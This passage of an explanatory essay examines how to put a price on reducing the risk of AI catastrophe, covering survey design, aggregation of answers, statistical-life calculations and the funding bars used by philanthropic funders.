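After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency that had to write rules for oil-spill damages, had a panel review contingent valuation. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) called for a random sample, few refusals, careful testing and publication of the full questionnaire. It also recommended that surveys remind people of their limited budgets and of other things the money could protect. Someone who might offer $50 to prevent one oil spill could not offer $50 for every environmental problem. An AI survey could similarly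 remind respondents of nuclear war and engineered pandemics before asking for a price.

Johnston and colleagues kept much of this in 2017 but relaxed several of the rules:

| | NOAA panel, 1993 | Johnston and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Preferably in person; telephone is cheaper, but mail is probably unreliable | Any suitable method, including the internet; telephone only with caution |
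| Paying or accepting | Ask about paying | Choose according to the situation, though paying often works better |
| Decision described | A referendum | A realistic and binding decision, which need not be a referendum |
| "No answer" option | Always offer it | Not always necessary |

A web survey of AI researchers with a 10% response rate would fall far short of the 1993 standard. The newer guidance would allow the web format, and Johnston and colleagues note that response rates are a poor guide to bias, but they would still expect the team to check whether people who didn't reply would have answered differently.

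The panel also told survey designers to choose the option that gives the lower value when in doubt. That makes sense in a lawsuit, where an inflated figure would make a company pay too much. For a funder deciding how much safety research to support, an underestimate could do as much harm as an overestimate.

### Paying to avoid a risk and accepting more of it

Arrow and colleagues preferred asking what people would pay because they feared that people would demand unrealistic compensation. A study of goose hunters in the 1970s supports part of this concern. According to Johnston and colleagues, hunters asked for about 60% more in a hypothetical sale of their permits than they accepted in cash. But hunters also said they would pay less for a permit than the cash price at which they would sell one, so asking about payment introduced a different error.

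For a small change in extinction risk, limited wealth explains little of the gap between the two measures. Take the person from the discussion of scope, who has $200,000, starts at a 10% risk and values survival at *v* = 9.1. That person would pay about $19,000 to bring the risk down to 9%. The compensation they would need for a rise to 11%, as a share *t* of their wealth, solves

0.89 × [*v* + ln(1 + *t*)] = 0.9 × *v*

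This gives about 10.8%, or $21,500. If a real respondent with similar wealth offered $19,000 but demanded $200,000, something else would have to explain most of the difference. The respondent might feel losses more keenly than gains, or believe that nobody has the right to sell other people's safety.

The gap is much wider for large risks. The same person would pay about $120,000 to eliminate the 10% risk but would need roughly $290 million to accept a rise from 10% to 50%, so even in a simple model the choice of question can change the answer a thousandfold.

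Johnston and colleagues say that asking people how much compensation they would accept can work where they could realistically pay less, such as through a cut in taxes or fees. An AI survey might ask respondents whether they would accept a tax rebate for every household in return for allowing companies to skip an inspection. But more respondents would probably reject the scenario, and a researcher who thinks the inspection is worthless would accept any rebate.

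### Refusing to name a price

Some researchers will vote no because they object to the question. They may think AI companies should pay to make their products safe, or refuse to put a price on human extinction. Economists call these protest answers because they don't show how much the person values the reduction in risk.

Arrow and colleagues recommended asking everyone why they voted yes or no, then sorting the replies. One of their example categories was that the oil companies should pay. In the invented vote, 40 of the 100 researchers asked about a $5,000 tax said no. Their reasons might be:

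| Reason for voting no | Researchers | What the vote shows about the value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't worth $5,000 to me | 14 | It is below $5,000 |
| AI companies should pay | 12 | It could be above or below $5,000 |
| The inspections wouldn't work | 8 | Little, since they are judging a different programme |
| Nobody should put a price on extinction | 6 | It could be very high, or they may reject all such trades |

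If the analyst counts every no as a no, which treats objections as indifference, support is 60%. The analyst could instead drop the 26 people who gave the last three reasons, assuming that they would otherwise have voted like everyone else. Support is then 60 out of 74, or 81%. If all 26 would have voted yes to a programme they believed in and considered fair, support would be 86%.

Johnston and colleagues found no agreement on how best to treat protest responses, so they advise publishing the rules for identifying them and showing how the result changes when they are removed. An AI survey should report all three figures. It should also check the yes votes for protests, because removing only the protest no votes would push the estimate up. A researcher might accept any tax to express that extinction is unthinkable, which is as much a protest as refusing to pay.

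Removing too many people can also make the sample unrepresentative. Arrow and colleagues warned that, after refusals and exclusions, the remaining respondents might be "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts". AI researchers are already experts, but heavy exclusions could leave only those who are comfortable putting a price on reducing catastrophic risk.

A "no answer" option may reduce the pressure to give a protest answer. The panel wanted follow-up questions to show whether people who chose it were indifferent, needed more information, preferred another way of deciding or were bored. In studies that Johnston and colleagues review, people who would have chosen this option generally voted no when it wasn't offered. Leaving it out might therefore change the share of yes votes little, but researchers wouldn't learn why people hesitated.

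### Answering to influence the result

A researcher who expects the survey to shape regulation may answer strategically. Suppose someone values safety inspections at $3,000 and the survey asks about a $20,000 tax. The truthful vote is no. But the researcher may vote yes if they think a high yes share will encourage lawmakers to require inspections and that nobody will collect the tax. A colleague who expects inspections to delay their own work could reject a $1,000 tax even if they value the extra safety at more than that.

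This problem can arise when a survey is consequential in only one of Zawojska's two senses. AI researchers could easily believe that a headline about their views would influence policy while doubting that they would ever have to pay. After the vote, the survey should ask how likely they think each outcome is. If support for a $20,000 tax comes mostly from people who expect the policy but not the payment, the analyst should treat it as support for inspections rather than as a measure of what respondents would pay. Those beliefs may also reflect how much someone likes the programme, so excluding these respondents wouldn't solve the problem.

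A single yes-or-no vote gives people a reason to be truthful only if they think their vote could affect the outcome and everyone would have to pay. Several votes or choice cards give a weaker reason, because people may use one answer to influence a later offer or the final policy. Open questions usually let people exaggerate without consequence, but they can be designed to encourage truthful answers. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe a lottery for consumer goods in which a participant names a maximum price and the organisers then draw a price at random. The participant must buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than the stated maximum, and otherwise can't buy.

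A survey team could adapt this to a vote. Each researcher would write down the highest tax they would accept, and the team would then draw a tax at random. Everyone whose maximum was at least that high would count as voting yes. A researcher who values the programme at $8,000 but writes $50,000 might help to pass a $30,000 tax. If they write $1,000, they might help to defeat a $5,000 tax that would be worth paying. Writing $8,000 avoids both mistakes, but this gives respondents a reason to answer truthfully only if they believe that the vote and the tax are real.

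### Savings, salaries and resignations

Real behaviour might seem a better guide than any survey. Business Insider asked six AI safety experts whether their fears had changed how they managed their money. Mint summarised their replies:

| Expert | View of the risk | Effect on savings or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction over the next century unless humanity changes course | Still saves for retirement |
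| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Has not paid into a 401(k), an American workplace pension, since leaving Google about ten years ago |
| David Krueger, Evitable | More than 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Has changed major personal and professional decisions |
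| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without adequate precautions | No change |

Yampolskiy argues that even a small chance of survival makes financial security worthwhile. His position makes more sense given that his 99.9% risk estimate covers a whole century. If the risk is the same every year, humanity has about a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years, and the risk in each decade is almost exactly 50%. That decade figure is close to the bottom of Soares's range, yet Yampolskiy saves and Soares has stopped paying into a pension.

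Saving money doesn't make extinction less likely, so these decisions show how the six people prepare for futures in which they survive, not how much they would pay to reduce the risk. Gleave saves more because he thinks superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs, while Mowshowitz keeps planning for retirement partly for his family's security and his own peace of mind. Six people chosen for an article also can't represent the field, as Business Insider acknowledged.

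Taking a lower salary to work on safety is closer to a purchase. A researcher who leaves a $500,000 job at an AI company for a $150,000 job at a safety charity gives up $350,000 a year. If they expect each year's work to lower extinction risk by a hundredth of a basis point, they are paying $35 million per basis point. If they expect a thousandth, they are paying $350 million. Few people could say which estimate of the risk reduction is more accurate, and the estimate should include only what the researcher adds beyond what the charity's next-best applicant would have achieved.

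The researcher may also have taken the pay cut for reasons other than safety, such as more interesting work or freedom to publish. Even if safety were the only reason, $350,000 would be a minimum estimate of how much the researcher values it, since they might have accepted a larger cut. A colleague who stays at the company may value safety just as highly but have children to support.

Resignations are even harder to interpret. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The AI Tipping Point* that Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew attention to AI safety. Someone who resigns publicly may hope that the attention will lower the risk far more than their absence from the company will. If so, they gave up part of the money in order to be heard. Others resign because they think the work is wrong, even if they expect a replacement to do the same job. They may give up a fortune without expecting any reduction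 in risk, so the amount can't be used to calculate how much they would pay to reduce it. The amount also depends on timing, because an employee who has already received valuable shares gives up less by leaving than one who is still waiting for them.

A small experiment with real money could avoid some of these problems. A survey team could give 200 AI researchers $500 each and ask them to vote, in groups of 20, on giving up $200 apiece to fund a safety-inspection project. The majority's decision would be binding for half the groups and hypothetical for the rest. If 60% voted yes in the hypothetical groups and 40% in the binding ones, researchers would seem to overstate their support by about half. But the sums would be far smaller than a $20,000 tax, and people may be freer with money they have just received. The vote also couldn't show how much researchers would pay to lower the risk by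 one basis point, because nobody could tell the groups how much their $4,000 would lower it.

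## Turning answers into a total and comparing it with calculated values

Suppose five people say that lowering the risk of AI catastrophe by one basis point is worth $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion, $20 billion and $100 trillion. The answers are invented, but those to Zhang's forum question were about as far apart. An analyst who wants a single figure has to combine them, and the choice of method can change the result 20,000-fold:

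| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | $1 billion |
| Geometric mean | $4.6 billion |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | $7 billion |
| Mean | $20 trillion |

To find the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root. The ordinary mean depends almost entirely on the $100 trillion answer. If that answer had been $200 trillion, the mean would have doubled and the geometric mean would have risen by 15%, while the other two results would have stayed the same.

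The mean and median differ much less for probabilities, because no answer can exceed 100%. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the mean risk estimate was less than twice the median.

### Which average to use

If respondents say what they would personally pay, the mean gives the total for the group, while the median is the highest equal tax that would win a majority vote. The $3 billion total for the *Exxon Valdez* spill corresponds to the median household payment, and using the mean would have roughly tripled it.

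The five invented answers, by contrast, are opinions about what a basis point is worth to society, so nobody will add them up and collect the money. If they were all guesses at the same quantity, the geometric mean would combine them sensibly, because a guess ten times too high would cancel out one ten times too low. But some of the disagreement is moral. One respondent may count only people now alive and another every future generation, and neither would accept an average of the two. Reporting the prices separately for people with different views about the future would be clearer.

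A larger sample doesn't make the mean much more stable. If one researcher in 100 would say $100 trillion, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. A single such answer would raise the sample's mean from billions of dollars to more than $1 trillion.

Trimming, or dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers, helps only if the analyst drops enough. If 500 respondents split evenly among the five prices, removing the top and bottom 5% would leave 75 people at $100 trillion, and the mean would still be about $17 trillion. Because the result depends on the share dropped, the analyst should set the rule before seeing the answers. Trimming is also easier to defend for typing errors than for considered views. The $100 trillion answer on the forum followed from a discount rate of 0.01%, so dropping it would exclude the view of someone who cares a great deal about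 the distant future.

### Refusals and infinite answers

A sixth person might refuse to name a price. If the analyst records a zero, the median falls to $550 million, halfway between the two middle answers, and the geometric mean falls to zero. If the analyst assumes that the person would pay any amount, the median rises to $10.5 billion, and both means become infinite. The median is the most stable of these averages, but the way the analyst records one refusal in six can still change it 19-fold.

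Some respondents will write "infinite". If the question is about their own money, the analyst can cap the answer at what they could raise. If it is about society's money, a cap is harder to set but still necessary. The $100 trillion answer is already close to a year of world economic output, and at that price, removing a 10% risk would cost centuries of output.

People who answer "infinite" may mean that they refuse to trade lives for money at all. An interviewer could ask whether they would close every hospital in the country to remove one basis point of risk. Anyone who says no has a limit, and a second question could help find it. Researchers can report separately how many people still answer "infinite", without assigning that answer a number.

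### Counting people or counting dollars

Even when every respondent gives an amount, a few rich respondents can outweigh the rest. For example, ten researchers might vote on a safety programme that would cost each of them $4,000. One would pay up to $50,000 and the other nine would pay up to $1,000. The programme would lose the vote nine to one, but it would pass a cost-benefit test because the mean is $5,900.

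The programme could still benefit everyone if the nine paid $900 each and the tenth paid the remaining $31,900. With equal taxes, however, the nine lose $3,000 each and the tenth gains $46,000. If the tenth person earns ten times as much as the others, a dollar might matter only a tenth as much to that person. The gain would then count as $4,600, less than the $27,000 that the others lose.

Economists have no neutral way to settle this. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes three rules that an AI serving humanity might follow: adding up everyone's welfare, averaging it, or considering only the worst-off person. The paper also points out that political leaders or the heads of AI companies may decide whether to deploy a dangerous system, and that they may fear extinction less than most people do. In that case, an average of everyone's preferences would poorly predict what happens.

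The analyst also has to decide whose payments to add up. The invented vote in an earlier section gave a lower bound of $12,950 per researcher for a one-point cut in risk. For 20,000 researchers, about the number AI Impacts invited, the total is $259 million. For 130 million American households, it would be almost $1.7 trillion. But the households didn't answer the survey, and most earn far less than researchers at AI companies, so the larger total would have no basis.

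### Multiplying a life by a risk

Economists can also calculate a value without asking anyone about AI, by using the value of a statistical life from studies of ordinary dangers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the official value of $10 million a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. That is more than yearly GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

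People could still afford this by spreading the payments over many years. Over two decades, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or almost 6% of GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. That condition is very demanding, because twenty years at 5% would cost $85,000 a person, so the spending would have to remove at least 85% of the one-percentage-point risk.

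To take effectiveness into account, Jones models a typical person who can give up some consumption for ten years to lower a one-time risk of extinction at the end. The best amount to spend, *x*, satisfies

*u′(c)* = −*δ′(x)* × *β* × *V*

The left side is the satisfaction the person loses by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −*δ′(x)* is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the risk, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. If the right side is smaller even for the first dollar, the person should spend nothing.

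In the main version, the risk is 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, or 0.25 percentage points. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
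|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% |

Mitigation that is too weak isn't worth much money, but very strong mitigation also reduces the best budget, because less spending finishes the job.

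Jones also gives a shortcut that suggests spending 40% of GDP. It understates how quickly returns diminish and assumes that each extra dollar is no harder to give up than the last. Correcting the returns alone lowers the figure to about 21%, and correcting the other assumption as well lowers it to 15.8%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% in almost two-thirds.

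These shares are hard to reconcile with the $10 million life value. Spending a full year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000. Yet the best plan in the model spends almost 1.6 years' GDP over the decade. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to count the benefits of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Counting all ten years' costs would make spending nothing the best choice in the main version of the model, and a rough calculation suggests the same for most of the simulations. The 15.8% figure would then apply to a starting risk of 10% instead of 1%.

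AI researchers' median estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, although that question included disempowerment and had no time limit. The problem with the model doesn't affect the simpler claim that removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person.

### A planner who pays forever

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who expects AI to bring very fast growth if humanity survives would give up 70% or more of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The share is so high partly because extinction would destroy a future much richer than the present. The result also assumes that every doubling of consumption brings the same gain in satisfaction.

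Under these assumptions, the largest share of consumption the planner would give up is

*t* = 1 − e^(−*p* × [ln *C* + *g* ÷ *ρ*])

where *p* is the risk removed, *g* is the growth rate, *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, and *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which a person would die. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the share is 87.5%. With 5% for both, it is 69%.

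The published results imply that *C* is about 47,000. Someone who consumes $47,000 a year would therefore die only if their consumption fell below $1 a year, which is unrealistically low. If the minimum were a hundredth of today's consumption, the 87.5% would fall to 77% and the 69% to 43%. The planner would still pay a great deal, but "70% or more" would no longer hold in every case.

The assumption about how people value extra wealth matters even more. Economists describe it with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 in the formula above. According to the paper, 1.5 is more realistic. At 1.5, the satisfaction wealth can bring has a ceiling, and someone at 47,000 times subsistence has already reached about 99.5% of it. Faster growth can add very little, so the planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction.

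With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the same change lowers the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in return for AI, from 45% to 0.28%. Surveys of AI researchers usually leave out questions about this kind of preference, though it could explain why two people who expect the same benefits from AI would accept very different risks.

### A government that counts only its own citizens

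In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should spend more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate from published risk estimates that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

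They then consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, or 181,500 expected lives saved in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion, well above the package's cost.

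Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures for most of these steps. With the less cautious figures of a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. They estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Those people's share of the $646 billion benefit is $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted.

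The weakest step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the figure means but gives little reason to believe it. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points.

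The calculation also can't show that AI safety spending passes the test on its own. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of spending, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On their cautious figures, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion, so the AI spending would have to reduce risk by at least 0.15 basis points to pay for itself.

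### Adding forecasters' probabilities

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. More than 200 people, including AI experts and superforecasters, spent four months on their answers. They estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 0.73%, and the AI experts put it at 5%.

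The post uses the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.73% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 10% of about 375 million Americans, that chance amounts to roughly 270,000 expected deaths. Lowering the risk by a hundredth, from 0.73% to about 0.72%, would prevent 2,700 of those deaths. At $7 million per life, discounted at 3% a year for 28 years, this reduction is worth about $8.4 billion. The same relative reduction in the 0.03% risk of extinction is worth $3.4 billion.

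The author had not checked the calculations, though the AI figures are easy to reproduce. A careless reader could mistake a 1% reduction in the risk, from 0.73% to 0.72%, for a reduction of one percentage point. A risk of 0.73% can't fall by a full point, and even from a higher starting risk, a fall that large would be worth well over 100 times as much.

The newest comparable probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. It used the same 10% threshold and asked experts to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts gave these chances of a catastrophe:

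| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Using the 2050 figures in the forum post's calculation and discounting from 2026 instead of 2022 gives a value of about $13 billion for removing a hundredth of the risk if progress is slow, and $65 billion if it is rapid. But removing one basis point of risk is worth about $13 billion in either case, because it saves the same number of lives.

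The same probabilities can replace the 1% in Jones's calculation. If a catastrophe kills at least 10% of people, each person has at least a 10% chance of dying in it. With rapid progress, the 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 means at least a 0.5% chance of death. Removing a 0.5% risk is worth $50,000 at $10 million a life. Spread over 24 years, that is about 2.5% of GDP a year, compared with 0.5% if progress is slow. Both figures could be much too low, because they are based on 90% of humanity surviving.

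### When a survey and a calculation disagree

Dividing each calculated value by the size of its risk reduction gives a price per basis point, counting only American lives:

| Calculation | Outcome made less likely | Value of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, for 330 million people | Extinction | $330 billion |
| Forum post, extinction by 2050 | Extinction | $113 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | At least 5 billion deaths | $65 billion |
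| Forum post, catastrophe by 2050 | Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | $12 billion |

All four results come from multiplying expected deaths by an official value of life. They differ in the share of people killed, the value of each life and the discounting. Jones's figure, for example, is about five times Shulman and Thornley's because Jones assumes that everyone dies rather than five in nine people, values each life at $10 million rather than $7 million, and doesn't discount for a ten-year wait. Because the calculations share a method, agreement between them is weak evidence that any of them is right. A survey would provide more independent evidence, so it is important to understand why its results might differ.

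In the hypothetical vote, researchers would pay at least $12,950 on average to remove one percentage point of risk, about an eighth of Jones's $100,000. The highest tax offered was only $50,000, and some respondents may have doubted that inspections would work. The $10 million could also be too high for this purpose. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies base their values mainly on the extra pay people receive for dangerous work, where the differences in risk are usually around 1 in 10,000.

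Their own calculation is fairly close to that range because the package lowers each American's risk by only about 5.5 in 10,000. By comparison, Jones's one-percentage-point cut is 100 in 10,000, and AI researchers' median estimate of 10% is 1,000 in 10,000. Multiplying 10% by $10 million gives $1 million per person, or nearly 12 years of GDP per person.

Most people could not afford such a payment. The person in the earlier example has $200,000 and would pay $2,000 to lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, which implies a value of about $2 million a life. Multiplying that by 10% suggests that the person would pay $200,000 to remove the whole risk, leaving nothing to live on. In the model, the most the person would pay was about $120,000, so a survey answer of $120,000 would be consistent with the value implied by the small reduction, despite being far below $200,000.

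A survey can also give a much higher value than these calculations, which leave out future generations. The mean of the five answers at the start is $20 trillion because one respondent included the value of a very long future. How much people care about the long-term future depends partly on whether the survey mentions it. Shulman and Thornley cite an experiment in which 23% of people thought human extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

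People may also fear extinction more than the same risk to themselves alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an evolutionary reason. Natural selection should have made people more averse to shared risks, because children can survive a parent's death but not extinction. If that is right, a value of life based on individual accidents will be too low when applied to extinction, even for people who care only about those now alive.

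Respondents may also have answered a different question, such as how a charity should spend its money. One commenter on the forum post replaced the government's $7 million value of a life with the $5,000 a charity needs to save one, which divides every figure by 1,400. For the whole world, the post's figures imply that reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth about $3 trillion using the government's value and $2 billion using the charity's cost. Someone who answers $1 billion may therefore still agree with the government about the value of a life.

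A survey team could investigate a mismatch by also asking each respondent about an ordinary danger. Suppose a researcher would pay $500 to lower their risk of dying in a road accident by 1 in 10,000. Removing a basis point of extinction risk would lower their risk of death by the same amount. If they would pay $5,000 for that, the other $4,500 is probably for their family, strangers or future generations. If they would pay only $50, they probably doubt that the programme would work, or haven't noticed that the two reductions are equally large.

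## How funders and governments use the results

No full valuation survey of AI researchers appears to exist, so no decision can be traced to one. The documented uses involve cruder material. A charity adviser has based a provisional funding standard on forum comments, and governments apply values that economists obtained by asking people about other dangers. Using AI researchers' valuations is still only a proposal.

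### Working one grant through a funding bar

A funder's bar is the most it will pay for a given amount of good. For catastrophic risk, this could be a price per basis point of risk reduction, and the funder would reject any grant that cost more.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, approved a $160 million grant that can serve as an example. The money is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which announces the grant, doesn't estimate how much it will lower the risk, so the estimates below are invented.

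Suppose a grantmaker puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or 1,000 basis points. Resolution has a 1% chance of finding a safety method that nobody else would have found in time. If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that AI companies adopt the method, which would then remove a tenth of the risk. The expected reduction is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.5 basis points

and the price is $160 million ÷ 0.5, or $320 million per basis point. The grant passes a bar of $1 billion and fails one of $100 million. If the chance of finding the method were 4% instead of 1%, the price would fall to $80 million and the grant would pass both. Few grantmakers could defend one of those percentages against the other.

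The size of the grant matters too. If the first $80 million of a $160 million grant would reduce risk by 0.45 basis points and the second $80 million by only 0.05, the second half costs $1.6 billion per basis point. A funder willing to pay up to $1 billion per basis point should then offer only $80 million, even though the full grant meets that limit on average.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity adviser SoGive commissioned, warns against setting the funding bar at the value of the lives at stake. As in the forum dispute, the right price depends on what else the money could buy. A survey of what researchers think a basis point of risk reduction is worth can therefore give a funder a ceiling, above which the money would do more good outside the field, but it doesn't show which safety projects to choose.

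The same work proposes two limits on the cost of removing a basis point of existential risk. The lower limit is all the money available for reducing the risk divided by the total risk. If funders had $9 billion and the risk were 18%, they could remove all of it at about $5 million per basis point. Using ranges for both inputs, the author gets an average of $5.4 million, and thinks funders should be eager to take any opportunity at that price. The upper limit is based on the largest project humanity could plausibly organise. If 30 million people each earned $50,000 a year for 20 years and removed a risk of 100%, each basis point would cost $3 billion. At a higher cost per basis point, even the whole world's effort couldn't solve the problem.

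The author places ordinary technical research on AI safety between the two, at a median of about $27 million per basis point of risk removed. This estimate rests on guesses about how much the whole field has reduced the risk and what it has cost. SoGive's editors doubted several inputs, and the author admits that the field may have done harm by drawing ambitious companies' attention to powerful AI. If so, a funding bar set in dollars per basis point would not help, because a grant that raises the risk has no cost per basis point removed.

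### Open Philanthropy's "last dollar"

The most prominent figure from a large funder is much higher, at $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. This is the figure that puzzled Zhang, and it came from 80,000 Hours' interview with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy.

The estimate was part of Open Philanthropy's attempt to work out how much good its last dollar would do. A foundation that plans to spend all its money should turn down a grant today if the least useful grant it will ever make would do more good per dollar. To find out how useful that grant might be, Open Philanthropy looked for work that could use billions of dollars, and chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens. It wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could still spend the entire budget well, and how that compared with helping people alive today.

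Cotra described the result as a conservative lower bound on the good a dollar could do, which makes it an upper bound on the price of reducing risk by one basis point. Open Philanthropy expected to be able to buy that reduction for $20 billion or less, and Cotra thought work on AI risk was currently more cost-effective. This resolves Zhang's puzzle, because a funder can believe that even its worst option for reducing risk does more good per dollar than global health work and still wait for a better option.

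Whether reducing catastrophic risk at a price of $20 billion does more good than funding global health depends on whose lives count. One forum reader divided $200 trillion by 8 billion people and got $25,000 per life, about five times what a very effective charity needs to save one. At that price, a donor who cares only about people now alive would do better to buy mosquito nets.

Open Philanthropy's next public account of its funding bar, Holden Karnofsky's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023), describes a ranking of past grants and gives no price per basis point. Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments in this area in November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had funded similar work, collapsed and the Meta shares of Open Philanthropy's main donors lost value. To set a new bar, team leaders ranked nearly all the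 grants of the previous 18 months, sometimes placing the first million dollars of a grant above the next million. Karnofsky merged the rankings, divided them into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with a sustainable budget. With a 5% return on investments, for instance, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year would use it up in 20 years.

The organisation decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. About 40% of its past spending in the area would have met the stricter standard, and about 70% the looser one. Karnofsky agreed that estimating each grant's value per dollar would be better in theory, but did not trust the recommendations from attempts so far enough to override informal judgement.

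Coefficient Giving now expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $168 million in 2024. Its announcement mentions grants "clearly above our bar" but doesn't put a number on the bar. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) does give a number for global health, where a grant must save a year of healthy life for every $100.

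That health bar implies a maximum price for AI grants per basis point of extinction risk removed. One basis point represents 800,000 expected deaths. If each person would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years, removing it saves 32 million healthy years, worth $3.2 billion at $100 each. An AI grant that removes a basis point for less than this would beat the marginal health grant even if future generations are ignored. Until July 2026, Coefficient Giving's health bar was twice as strict, so the maximum would have been $1.6 billion. It doubled mainly because the funder expects more money, not because its view of how bad extinction would be changed.

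### How an off-the-cuff figure spreads

On 21 September 2022, ten months after asking the forum what a basis point was worth, Zhang added a warning to the answer that the figures of $100 million to $1 billion were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". Zhang didn't think it crazy to use them when time was short, but worried that too many later writings and large decisions would depend on them. That could cause an information cascade, in which people copy an early guess and others mistake the copies for independent support.

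By then, Zhang also saw more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them. But Zhang considered overspending on a marginal project a worse mistake than underspending, which was a reason for caution.

According to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, one researcher worked backwards from Zhang's estimate to price many of the effective altruism movement's activities in an unpublished document. In *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism*, SoGive collected answers from Zhang's discussion and a similar one, found a median of $1 billion per basis point, and converted this into a tentative "Gold Standard" of £750 million for judging charities.

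SoGive quoted Zhang's warning in full beside the figures. Its own calculation gave £4 billion when it counted only people now alive, at £5,000 a life, and absurdly large sums when it counted a vast future. SoGive set those results aside because almost every project would meet such a standard, so it wouldn't help donors choose. The median has different weaknesses. The answers behind it weren't independent, since at least one commenter arrived at a figure by reacting to Zhang's $100 million, and others answered different questions about budgets, lives and central planners.

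The choice among all these bars matters far more than most details of a grant. To pass each one, the $160 million for Resolution would have to achieve the following:

| Price per basis point | Origin of the figure | Reduction the grant must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | All available money divided by all the risk | 30 basis points |
| $27 million | Guess at the record of AI safety research | 6 basis points |
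| $100 million | Lower end of Zhang's range | 1.6 basis points |
| $1 billion | SoGive's median of forum answers | 0.16 basis points |
| $3 billion | Largest project humanity could organise | 0.05 basis points |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" | 0.008 basis points |

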